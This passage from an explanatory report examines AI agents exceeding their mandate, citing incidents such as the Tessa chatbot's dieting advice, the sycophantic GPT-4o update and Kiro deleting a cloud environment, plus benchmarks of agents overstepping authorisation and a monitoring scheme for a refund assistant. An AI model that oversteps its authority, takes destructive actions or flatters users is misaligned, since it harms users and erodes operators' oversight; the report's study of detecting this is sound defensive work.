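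To see what the search had missed, they screened a random 280 of the other 2,775 records and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, so the 695 in the collection are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

Two of the researchers then developed 12 categories of failure from 200 of the incidents and revised the categories more than 16 times. An incident can belong to several categories. To measure their agreement, both researchers coded the same 139 incidents and used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories and was lowest for drift, one of the two categories that most resemble scope creep.

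### Drift and overextended authority

Wang and colleagues coded 56 incidents, or 8%, as "accumulated behavioral drift", where an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or the user's wishes over repeated interactions. They coded 44, or 6%, as "overextension of delegated authority", where permission granted for one purpose carries over into other activities. An incident can have both codes, so the two categories together cover between 56 and 100 incidents.

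Neither category requires retraining. One of the drift incidents is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to its users' messages in 2016 and became racist and abusive within 16 hours. In another, an AI agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and its customers repeatedly persuaded it to give away goods and set prices to zero until the business went broke. Tay's behaviour changed through use, but its job was open-ended conversation. The vending agent had a narrower job, but the researchers describe no update to its model.

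In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person sign-off. It deleted and recreated a computing environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro exceeded the authority Amazon meant to give it because of the access it inherited, not because of anything it had learned.

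In another kind of case, the assistant's mandate shrank but its access stayed the same. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. An audit that checked only whether Copilot's access had grown would have missed this.

These counts do not show how often agents drift, because the databases don't record how many agents ran without incident. As Wang and colleagues point out, the databases may also over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and failures that companies catch internally rarely appear.

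The counts are even less informative about causes, because the categories describe what people experienced and press reports seldom explain how a developer trained a system. A support assistant that had learned to exceed its refund limit might be coded as drift, overextended authority, or "boundary violation", the largest category with 261 incidents. Nobody could tell from the category alone whether retraining on escalated cases had contributed.

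### Tessa, a scripted chatbot that began to write its own answers

Tessa was a chatbot that guided women at risk of an eating disorder through a prevention programme called Body Positive. Researchers at several universities, including Washington University and Stanford, wrote its replies in advance. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, offered Tessa on its website from February 2022.

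*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers refined Tessa before that launch. For six months, seven of them read its conversations with users at least once a month. They reviewed about 52,000 user comments in no more than 60 hours. For questions the script did not cover, the team wrote replies stating that Tessa had no good answer and directing the user back to the programme. The team also switched off some functions of the wider platform that kept interrupting the sessions, but left the core content unchanged.

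As in the shop's retraining, people reviewed the cases Tessa could not handle and used them to improve it. But a person decided what each new reply would cover, so Tessa improved without taking on new subjects. The developers hoped to eventually train an AI-driven version on a larger set of conversations. They also recommended continuing the reviews after the programme was finished, because later changes could cause unexpected problems.

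Cass made such a change later in 2022. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that a "systems upgrade" gave Tessa a generative AI question-and-answer feature, which could write new replies. Tessa could now answer questions that the script used to turn away.

Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA approved this change. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said that nobody had told the organisation and that it would not have agreed. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA did not pay for the service and believed the original closed system was still running. Neither report quotes the contract. Even if it allowed Cass to upgrade the software, that would not clearly mean NEDA had decided Tessa should give open-ended advice to people at risk of an eating disorder.

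Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to the answers. These precautions offered little protection against Tessa's failure, because advice on cutting calories can come from a respectable source and still harm this audience.

There were also warnings. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who directed another eating-disorder organisation, complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the script, but the researchers denied this. He also said that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, though Thompson did not know which event he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA saw the generative feature's output months before the scandal without realising what had produced it.

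The problem became public in May 2023, when news that NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline led many people to try Tessa. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder. Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about the conversation and sent NEDA screenshots. Less than a day later, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

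NEDA's first explanations suggest that it did not understand the chatbot it was running. It told Cheddar News that someone had "hacked" the chatbot and that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) quotes Thompson's statement blaming "bad actors" and gives her estimate that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off-message.

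That is about 25 messages. Most of the 25,000 may have had nothing to do with dieting, so the share of weight-loss questions that Tessa answered badly would be more useful, but NEDA did not give it. Such a low overall rate also makes the problem hard to find by random sampling, since a reviewer who read 100 messages would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing even one bad reply. Asking Tessa a few questions about losing weight, as Maxwell did, was a much better test.

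*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm already judged the tone of users' comments. Chan and colleagues call the original a hybrid. But people had written all of its replies in advance, so the algorithm could not compose a diet plan. A standard reply could be unsuitable, as when Tessa praised the "great qualities" of a user who had just written "I hate my appearance". The team then added replies for negative comments and used the algorithm to choose among them.

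Tessa clearly had a narrow mandate. A software upgrade widened its scope and, if Thompson's account is right, NEDA did not notice. Cass knew about the upgrade, so whether anyone "responsible" noticed depends on which organisation had the authority to set Tessa's limits. There is no evidence that Cass trained the new feature on Tessa's conversations or on questions passed to a person.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

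In OpenAI's incident, unlike Tessa's, user feedback did shape the training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

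OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning stage of training, which already rewarded qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

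OpenAI's standard tests of the release generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, which the company's published rules for its models discouraged. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, first published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH won the user trial. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

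The user trial was a weak check on this problem because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' opinion was more independent, and it was right, but their doubts did not stop the release.

Users complained publicly as soon as the update was out. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

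The previous version was also too sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a release from late March, known as GG, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH only with GG would therefore have understated how much more sycophantic the model had become. Comparing a new version with the original, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, addresses this weakness.

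OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes.

The incident meets only one of the four tests, the one about updating from use. ChatGPT is a general assistant, a thumbs-down is not an escalation, and the update changed the manner of its answers more than the range of requests it handled. People inside OpenAI also noticed the problem before the launch. The incident is still good evidence for one step of scope creep because it shows, as Cursor's reward failures do, that training on users' reactions can push a live product away from its developer's intentions while the results of the usual evaluations look fine.

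### A refund agent and a bank of forbidden images

Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the IT services company Kyndryl, tells the story closest to the shop's. A customer persuaded an unnamed company's support agent to issue a refund, then left a glowing public review. The agent began granting refunds more freely, against company policy, because it was now working towards customer satisfaction.

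If this is accurate, the agent learned from use and exceeded its refund limit. But it learned from a customer's review, and staff answers to escalated cases play no part in the story. How it learned is also unclear, because one review would barely change a model's weights. The agent may have kept a record of successful conversations, or the company may have trained it on satisfaction scores. The search did not trace the story to a named company or an original report. Kyndryl also advises businesses on controlling AI agents, so the story is useful to it as marketing. The story is therefore better treated as a plausible illustration than as a documented incident.

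The evidence is firmer for an automated system at Meta that spread a human mistake. Meta keeps banks of images that violate its rules, and software removes matching copies from its platforms. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. The cartoon broke no rules, but Meta had added it to a bank by mistake, and the software removed it from many people's posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

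The error was in the image bank. The software was still doing its original task, removing copies of banked images, and no model learned anything. The case clearly shows how one person's decision can become an automated rule that outlasts repeated corrections. About 210 successful appeals each restored a post, but none removed the image from the bank. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the source of such errors.

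The shop could have the same problem with knowledge-base entries or training examples. If a manager reverses one $260 refund, the example that led the assistant to grant it stays in the training set unless somebody traces the mistake back to it.

The table applies the four tests to the main incidents:

| Incident | Narrow mandate | Updated from use | Escalated cases in the data | Scope grew unnoticed |
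|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No | Yes | No evidence | No, users noticed within hours |
| Tessa, 2022–2023 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | By NEDA's account, yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vending agent, 2025 | Yes | No retraining described | No evidence | Unclear |
| Kiro, 2025 | Yes, for its task | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, through inherited access |
| Refund agent, as Amla tells it | Probably | Apparently | No evidence | Apparently |
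| Meta's image bank | Yes | Yes, with reviewers' decisions | Unclear | No, an error spread |

### Why no known incident passes all four tests

One explanation is that such incidents are rare because few assistants may both train on staff decisions and act alone. Of the systems in earlier sections, Airbnb's pilot had a person send every reply, the Keeta team took only the wording from human agents, and several vendors ask someone to approve each new piece of knowledge. But developers who publish detailed accounts of their training are probably more careful than average, so their systems are a poor guide to other developers' systems.

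Another explanation is that nobody detects the incidents. Tessa ran with its generative feature for at least five months before NEDA understood what the feature was. Both Tessa and the GPT-4o update became public issues because users disliked or feared what they saw. A customer who receives a $260 refund has no reason to complain, and the shop's reports would show faster service and fewer escalations. Meta's case is more worrying because users complained successfully and nobody fixed the cause.

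Companies may also find such problems and not disclose them. OpenAI published its explanation after a public outcry. Cursor described its reward failures voluntarily, but a shop that discovers unauthorised refunds can add a spending cap without telling anyone. It can also raise the refund limit to $300, which brings the refunds within policy and leaves little evidence of the earlier creep.

These explanations can combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 companies have had a full case of scope creep, that each had a 20% chance of noticing it, and that those who noticed had a 10% chance of publishing it. The expected number of published cases would be

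50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1

and there would be about a 36% chance of no published case at all. The absence of a known example is therefore compatible with dozens of real ones.

Failure to detect has the most direct support of the three explanations, because in both the Tessa and image bank cases an organisation missed a problem it had evidence of. Rarity is still possible, but nobody has published the figure needed to judge it, which is how many companies train assistants on escalated cases and let them act on the results.

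The databases could also already contain a full case that nobody could recognise from its record. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how autonomously an agent was running, whether there was a checkpoint before the harmful action, or whether anyone could undo the result. To identify scope creep, a record would also need the assistant's written mandate, the date of its last update, the data used in that update, and the escalation rate before and after it. Journalists established some of this for Tessa by questioning both organisations. For most incidents, press reports are the only source.

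### Whether reporting laws would capture such a case

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Wang and colleagues mention this duty as one reason to keep better records. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

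The shop's refunds would not qualify, both because a refund assistant is not high-risk and because the harm is too small. If the triage assistant from the previous section stopped passing doubtful messages to nurses and a patient died as a result, that could qualify, and the provider would then have to report the death. If the same change caused no serious harm, Article 73 would not require a report, even though the operating boundary had moved just as far.

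Even under this duty, a provider can report only what it knows about and can plausibly connect to its system. Someone would have to notice that the missed emergency was the kind of case the assistant used to escalate. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems also do not apply yet.

Routine reports would be more likely than incident reports to capture scope creep. Doctronic's monthly reports to Utah, for example, are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. They could show a sudden rise in accepted requests before any patient was harmed, though an official would still have to ask what caused the rise.

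## Tests and monitors that detect overstepping

An operator can look for overstepping without waiting for incident reports, which usually come after harm. In 2026, several research groups published tests that give an AI agent a task, a limit and an opportunity to exceed the limit. The researchers didn't design these tests for retrained assistants, but an operator can use much of the same method.

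### Drift within a single task

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Cao, Zeng and colleagues gave 13 language models 648 simulated tasks in areas such as finance, IT and office work. In one task, the agent has to draft a follow-up email to a customer. It already has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer history and a manager's mailbox. Searching them might improve the email, but nobody authorised the agent to do so.

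The researchers describe an agent's boundary as B = (D, T, S, H), which stands for the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. An agent drifts when it crosses any of these limits in pursuit of the user's goal, without an attacker prompting it. There are therefore four kinds of drift:

- Data drift is reading information beyond what the agent may access, such as the manager's mailbox.
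- Tool drift is using tools beyond the permitted capabilities.
- Scope drift is doing more than the user asked for.
- Time drift is carrying on, or making new plans, after the job should have ended.

All four occur within one task, whereas scope creep builds up over rounds of retraining.

Each task comes with a list of forbidden tool calls, each labeled with the reason it is forbidden, such as an explicit prohibition or a risky step that a reasonable professional would confirm first. A run counts as drifting if any of the agent's calls matches the tool name and arguments of an entry on the list. This makes the scoring consistent, but it misses any overstepping that isn't on the list.

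The table shows eight of the 13 models:

| Model | Runs that finished the task | Runs with drift | Runs that finished without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
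| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that finished the most tasks generally drifted the most. Llama-4-Maverick had the fewest violations, but it seldom finished a task. Data drift was the most common kind for almost every model.

These rates do not measure how often agents drift in ordinary work, because the researchers kept a task only if trial models drifted in at least two of eight runs. Drifting was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks were finished without drifting by at least one model. But when a person checked 20 tasks, the permitted route worked in only 70% of them.

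Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four newer models on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of all 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs that finished the task, so finishing a task is little evidence that an agent stayed within its limits. Unlike in Cao and colleagues' study, models that finished more tasks did not overstep more. This may be because three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, which left little variation to compare.

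About 37% of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it caused no direct safety or privacy harm. A monitor that checks only for damage would miss these cases, as it would a $260 refund that pleases the customer.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% when they didn't. The simulated user always refused forbidden proposals, but real users might approve some. Even so, if an assistant asks fewer questions after retraining, the operator has reason to check whether it also oversteps more.

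### A small firm that leaves the limits unwritten

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an investment firm in Hong Kong with 38 staff and no security team. An AI agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The firm could lawfully contact only current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main experiment, 14 of the firm's 415 contact records met all three conditions.

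In one version, the agent's instructions included these conditions, while in the other they described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to ignore a rule.

The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were stated and in 13 of 15 when they were not. In the worst run without stated conditions, it emailed 220 people. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the version with stated conditions, but that figure appears to come from a test with only three complaints.

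The agent's searches were a more sensitive warning sign than its emails. Even with the conditions stated, it searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs. The emails were well written and contained correct figures, so a compliance officer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong. To detect the breach, the officer would have had to compare the recipients with the list of people the firm was allowed to contact.

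The condition the agent dropped depended on the firm's records. It dropped the investor requirement with one set of records and the consent requirement with another, where dropping consent added far more people. Two firms could therefore give the same agent the same instructions and have different problems.

Voroshilov then tested four controls: stating the purpose in every turn, restricting the contact search, logging authorised against actual scope, and checking each action before it happens. Together they eliminated unlawful contact in all 15 runs that had left the purpose unstated. This evidence is promising, but it comes from a small simulation, mostly with one model. Voroshilov also designed the controls and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

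### Removing a stated scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which a coding agent might do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk files and the only copy of a set of passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

In a separate set of 76 scenarios, each prompt had two versions, one with a section stating what the user had agreed to and one without it. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate for two other models, from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

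The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A stated scope probably helps, but 17 points is a poor estimate of its general effect.

The result also shows that a test whose prompt states the limit mainly measures whether the agent follows the prompt. The shop could run each test with and without its written policy in the prompt. If a version respects the $200 limit only when the policy is present, a later edit to the prompt could lead it to exceed the limit.

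Having a scope policy may matter more than how it is worded. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study, found no significant difference in violations between a short, casual statement of scope and a formal document with headings.

How often the model overstepped depended heavily on the software around it. In the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The shop should therefore test its assistant in the software that customers use.

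None of these studies compares a model before and after retraining on the cases it escalated, so they can't show whether such retraining makes overstepping more common. An operator could find out by giving the same test to every version of its assistant.

### A monitoring scheme for a retrained assistant

The six-step scheme below draws on these tests and on the problems described in earlier sections. There is evidence for several of the steps, but not for the scheme as a whole.

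#### 1. Write down the allowed and forbidden case types

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, suggests a similar record for security agents, with one row for each kind of work. Each row states how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for it and when the permission expires. The shop's version could look like this:

| Case type | What the assistant may do | Who answers for it | Permission expires |
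|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200, clear evidence | Decide | Head of support | 30 June |
| Refund up to $200, unclear evidence | Decide if confident, otherwise pass to staff | Head of support | 31 March |
| Refund above $200 | Collect the details and pass to staff | Head of support | 30 June |
| Anything else | Pass to staff | Head of support | No expiry |

The last row matters because it makes passing a case to staff the default for anything the shop did not foresee.

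There is good evidence for writing down the limits of an assistant's authorisation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic checkers that approve or block actions in three coding products. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation. For 132 of 143 such actions, the rule forbidding the action did not appear in the request or in earlier tool results.

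Without a statement of the rules, the checkers approved between 67% and 92% of these 132 actions. Adding a short one cut that to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. These results are close to a best case, because the added statements contained exactly the rules the researchers used for scoring, and a real list would have gaps.

#### 2. Run a fixed set of forbidden cases before each release

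The shop would write perhaps 100 requests that the assistant must pass to staff, keep them out of the training data and run them on every new version. Some should be paired with an allowed request that differs only in the relevant detail, such as a $210 refund and an otherwise identical $190 one. The set also needs plenty of requests the assistant may handle itself, because an assistant that escalates everything would pass a test without them.

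The assistant should handle these requests with working copies of its tools, because asking it what it would do is not enough. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) compared how ten models judged a proposed action with what they did when carrying out the task themselves. Every model chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Tests should also run each request several times, because a single run can miss tasks on which the assistant drifts only some of the time. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57% of individual runs, but on 66% of tasks it drifted in at least one of four attempts.

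The shop should compare the results with the previous version's and the original's. Even if the assistant refers all 100 forbidden requests to staff, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be about 3%. With 80 large refunds a week, that would be two or three unauthorised decisions a week.

#### 3. Record a reason for every escalation

The log needs at least three categories of reasons for escalating: the assistant lacks a fact, is unsure of the answer, or has no authority to decide. It should allow more than one reason per case. Pochampally separates asking for permission from asking for information because they need different remedies.

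When ordinary code can identify the reason for an escalation, such as an amount above the limit, it should record that reason. In other cases, the staff member who takes over can confirm or correct the reason the assistant gave. Developers can then use these reasons as training labels.

#### 4. Count volumes by case type

For each type on the list, the shop would count how many requests arrived, were settled by the assistant and were escalated. Counting each type separately shows changes that the overall escalation rate can hide.

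The counts rely on correct labels, so the labels shouldn't come only from the assistant being monitored. The refund system already records how much it paid out, so the shop can search it every day for payments above $200 that no staff member approved. This would find every such payment without sampling.

#### 5. Review a random sample of cases that were not escalated

Some violations do not appear in the payment system. An assistant might promise a refund in the chat, or start giving advice on a subject that nobody listed. A person has to read cases that the assistant settled alone to find these violations.

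Reviewers should see the steps that led to each answer as well as the answer itself, since the investment firm's emails looked fine on their own. Reviewers should also judge separately whether the decision was correct and whether the assistant had the authority to make it.

#### 6. Name a person who approves new types

If reviewers find a new type of case, or developers want to add one, the head of support decides whether the assistant may handle it. Until then, staff answers to such cases stay out of the training data, and the cases may be included only as examples of what to pass on.

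The same person should approve any change to the fixed tests. Otherwise a developer whose new version fails on $210 refunds could reclassify them as allowed, and the release would pass even though no one had extended the assistant's mandate.

### How many cases to review

Suppose a share p of the cases the assistant settled alone fall outside its mandate. The chance that n random reviews include at least one of them is

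1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this chance at least 95%, the shop needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the assistant takes over all 80 large refunds among 1,000 weekly requests, p is 8% and the shop needs 36 reviews. Rarer violations require many more:

| Share of cases outside the mandate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The formula treats the pool of cases as very large. If a single week's 1,000 cases contained exactly five violations, reviewing about 450 cases would be enough for the shop to find one.

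If the shop reviewed only escalated cases, it would have the selective-label problem again. It would find none of these violations, however many cases it checked, because the assistant no longer escalates the cases where they occur.

A sample of 36 reviews could also easily contain no violations even if the true rate were 3% or 4%, or 30 to 40 cases a week.

### Having an outside system reauthorise a change of task

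Reviews find violations after they happen, but *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes a control that acts earlier. It addresses cases where an agent keeps a legitimate goal but finds a workaround that exceeds the authority it received for the original task. Each time the task changes materially, the surrounding system, instead of the agent, would decide whether the new action is permitted.

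At the shop, a customer might ask for a $90 refund, then ask the assistant to send it to a different bank account. Changing the account is a new task, even though it helps complete the refund. The software would pause, look up account changes in the written list, allow the action, block it or pass it to staff, and log the decision.

Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends a narrower check, in which the software reloads the task and its limits after a context reset, before the agent uses another tool. A reset can happen when a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once and the software clears the conversation or replaces part of it with a summary. Zava cites an October 2026 OpenAI report about an agent that turned to an unrelated, malicious email task after such a reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient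 to a message but never ran them.

These proposals address changes during a task, so they would not automatically catch scope creep from retraining. A $260 refund involves the same task and tool as a $160 one. The outside system would stop the larger refund only if the written list treated refunds above $200 as a separate type. The shop could also treat each retrained version as a material change and give it only the previous version's permissions until the head of support extends them.

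The outside system also has to recognise a violation. Ordinary code can reliably check a limit on an amount of money, but a vaguer limit may need another language model. Yang and colleagues found that such a model can be very unreliable without written rules, and that stronger models did not consistently help. In a repeat test in OpenAI's Codex, the usual checker approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions, and a stronger one approved 82. An operator that uses a model as a checker should not train it on the same staff approvals as the assistant, because both could then learn to accept $260 refunds.

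This kind of reauthorisation has no settled standard. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group responsible for OAuth held meetings in September on how authorisation should work when agents act with less human involvement. The proposals are at different stages, and discussing them does not make them standards. For now, an operator would have to build much of the system itself or rely on its vendor.

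### What the scheme costs

In the worked model, an assistant that improves while respecting the $200 limit saves the shop 120 staff reviews a week. Using 36 of those for random checks seems reasonable, but 598 checks would be about five times the number of reviews saved.

The shop could instead spread the larger number of reviews over time. At 36 reviews a week, it would take about 17 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 0.5% of cases. By then the assistant would have made around 85 unauthorised decisions, which may be tolerable for small refunds but not for medical advice. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for instance, eventually reduces doctors' reviews to 5–10% of prescription renewals. Reviewing 5% of 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal a violation that affects 8% of them, but would have less than a one-in-four chance of revealing one that affects 0.5%.

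Checks can also slow the assistant down, though early limits may reduce the delay. Voroshilov's agent took 19 to 25 steps with all four controls, but 38 to 51 with only the log and the final check before each action, because it kept trying to send emails that the check blocked.

### Case types nobody listed

A fixed set of forbidden cases can reveal only the violations its writers thought to specify. Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both acknowledge this weakness in their own benchmarks. Repeating the same tests can't solve it, and a perfect score may give the operator false confidence.

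Escalating unlisted case types by default helps if the system recognises that a case is new, but it may mistake the case for a familiar type. For example, if a customer asks whether a broken lamp could have caused a fire, the assistant might treat the message as an ordinary refund request and answer the safety question while handling the claim.

Random review is the scheme's best protection against such cases because nobody has to predict them first. When reviewers find one, the shop can add it to the list and the fixed tests. The list will still lag behind what customers ask, so a high-risk assistant needs narrower tools as well as a longer list.

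### Reviewers who approve by habit

After reading hundreds of sound decisions, a reviewer may start to approve cases without much thought. The sampling formula holds only if reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, an 8% violation rate is as hard to detect as a 4% one, and the number of reviews needed rises from 36 to 74.

The shop can measure how often reviewers miss violations by adding a few known ones to the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If a reviewer approves a planted $260 refund, earlier approvals may also be unreliable. Planted cases take some time, and the shop must keep them out of the training data and the real counts.

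Some disagreement comes from unclear rules. Pochampally had three people label 156 scenarios according to whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. A reviewer with a written list has a firmer basis for objecting than one who judges each case by what seems reasonable.

Approving requests out of habit is more dangerous when the head of support authorises new types of case, since one careless signature can admit thousands of cases. An expiry date on the permission gives the shop another chance to notice the mistake, but only if renewing it requires looking at recent cases.

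### Limits that stop useful learning

Strict controls can prevent overstepping by keeping an assistant from doing its work. Cao and colleagues ran some models in a framework that makes a plan and then carries it out. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, drift fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that finished the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. In Voroshilov's simulation, two runs with only the log and the final check reached no clients.

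Users seem to complain more about agents that overstep than about agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 81 user reports of agents seeking unnecessary permission or input, compared with 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 498 of agents going beyond the intended task. Users may be more likely to report overstepping, so these counts do not show which problem is more common.

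Developers can limit an assistant's authority without restricting how it reasons or what it learns. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive fraud and safety issues to people without prescribing every step its AI agents take. A Lyft engineer warned that overly scripted workflows can stop agents from handling situations the developers did not foresee.

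The shop's assistant could likewise keep learning to interpret blurred photos, find the right order and settle refunds up to $200. It could also learn to summarize a $260 claim for the staff member who decides it. If the summaries are consistently good, the head of support can use them as evidence for raising the limit.
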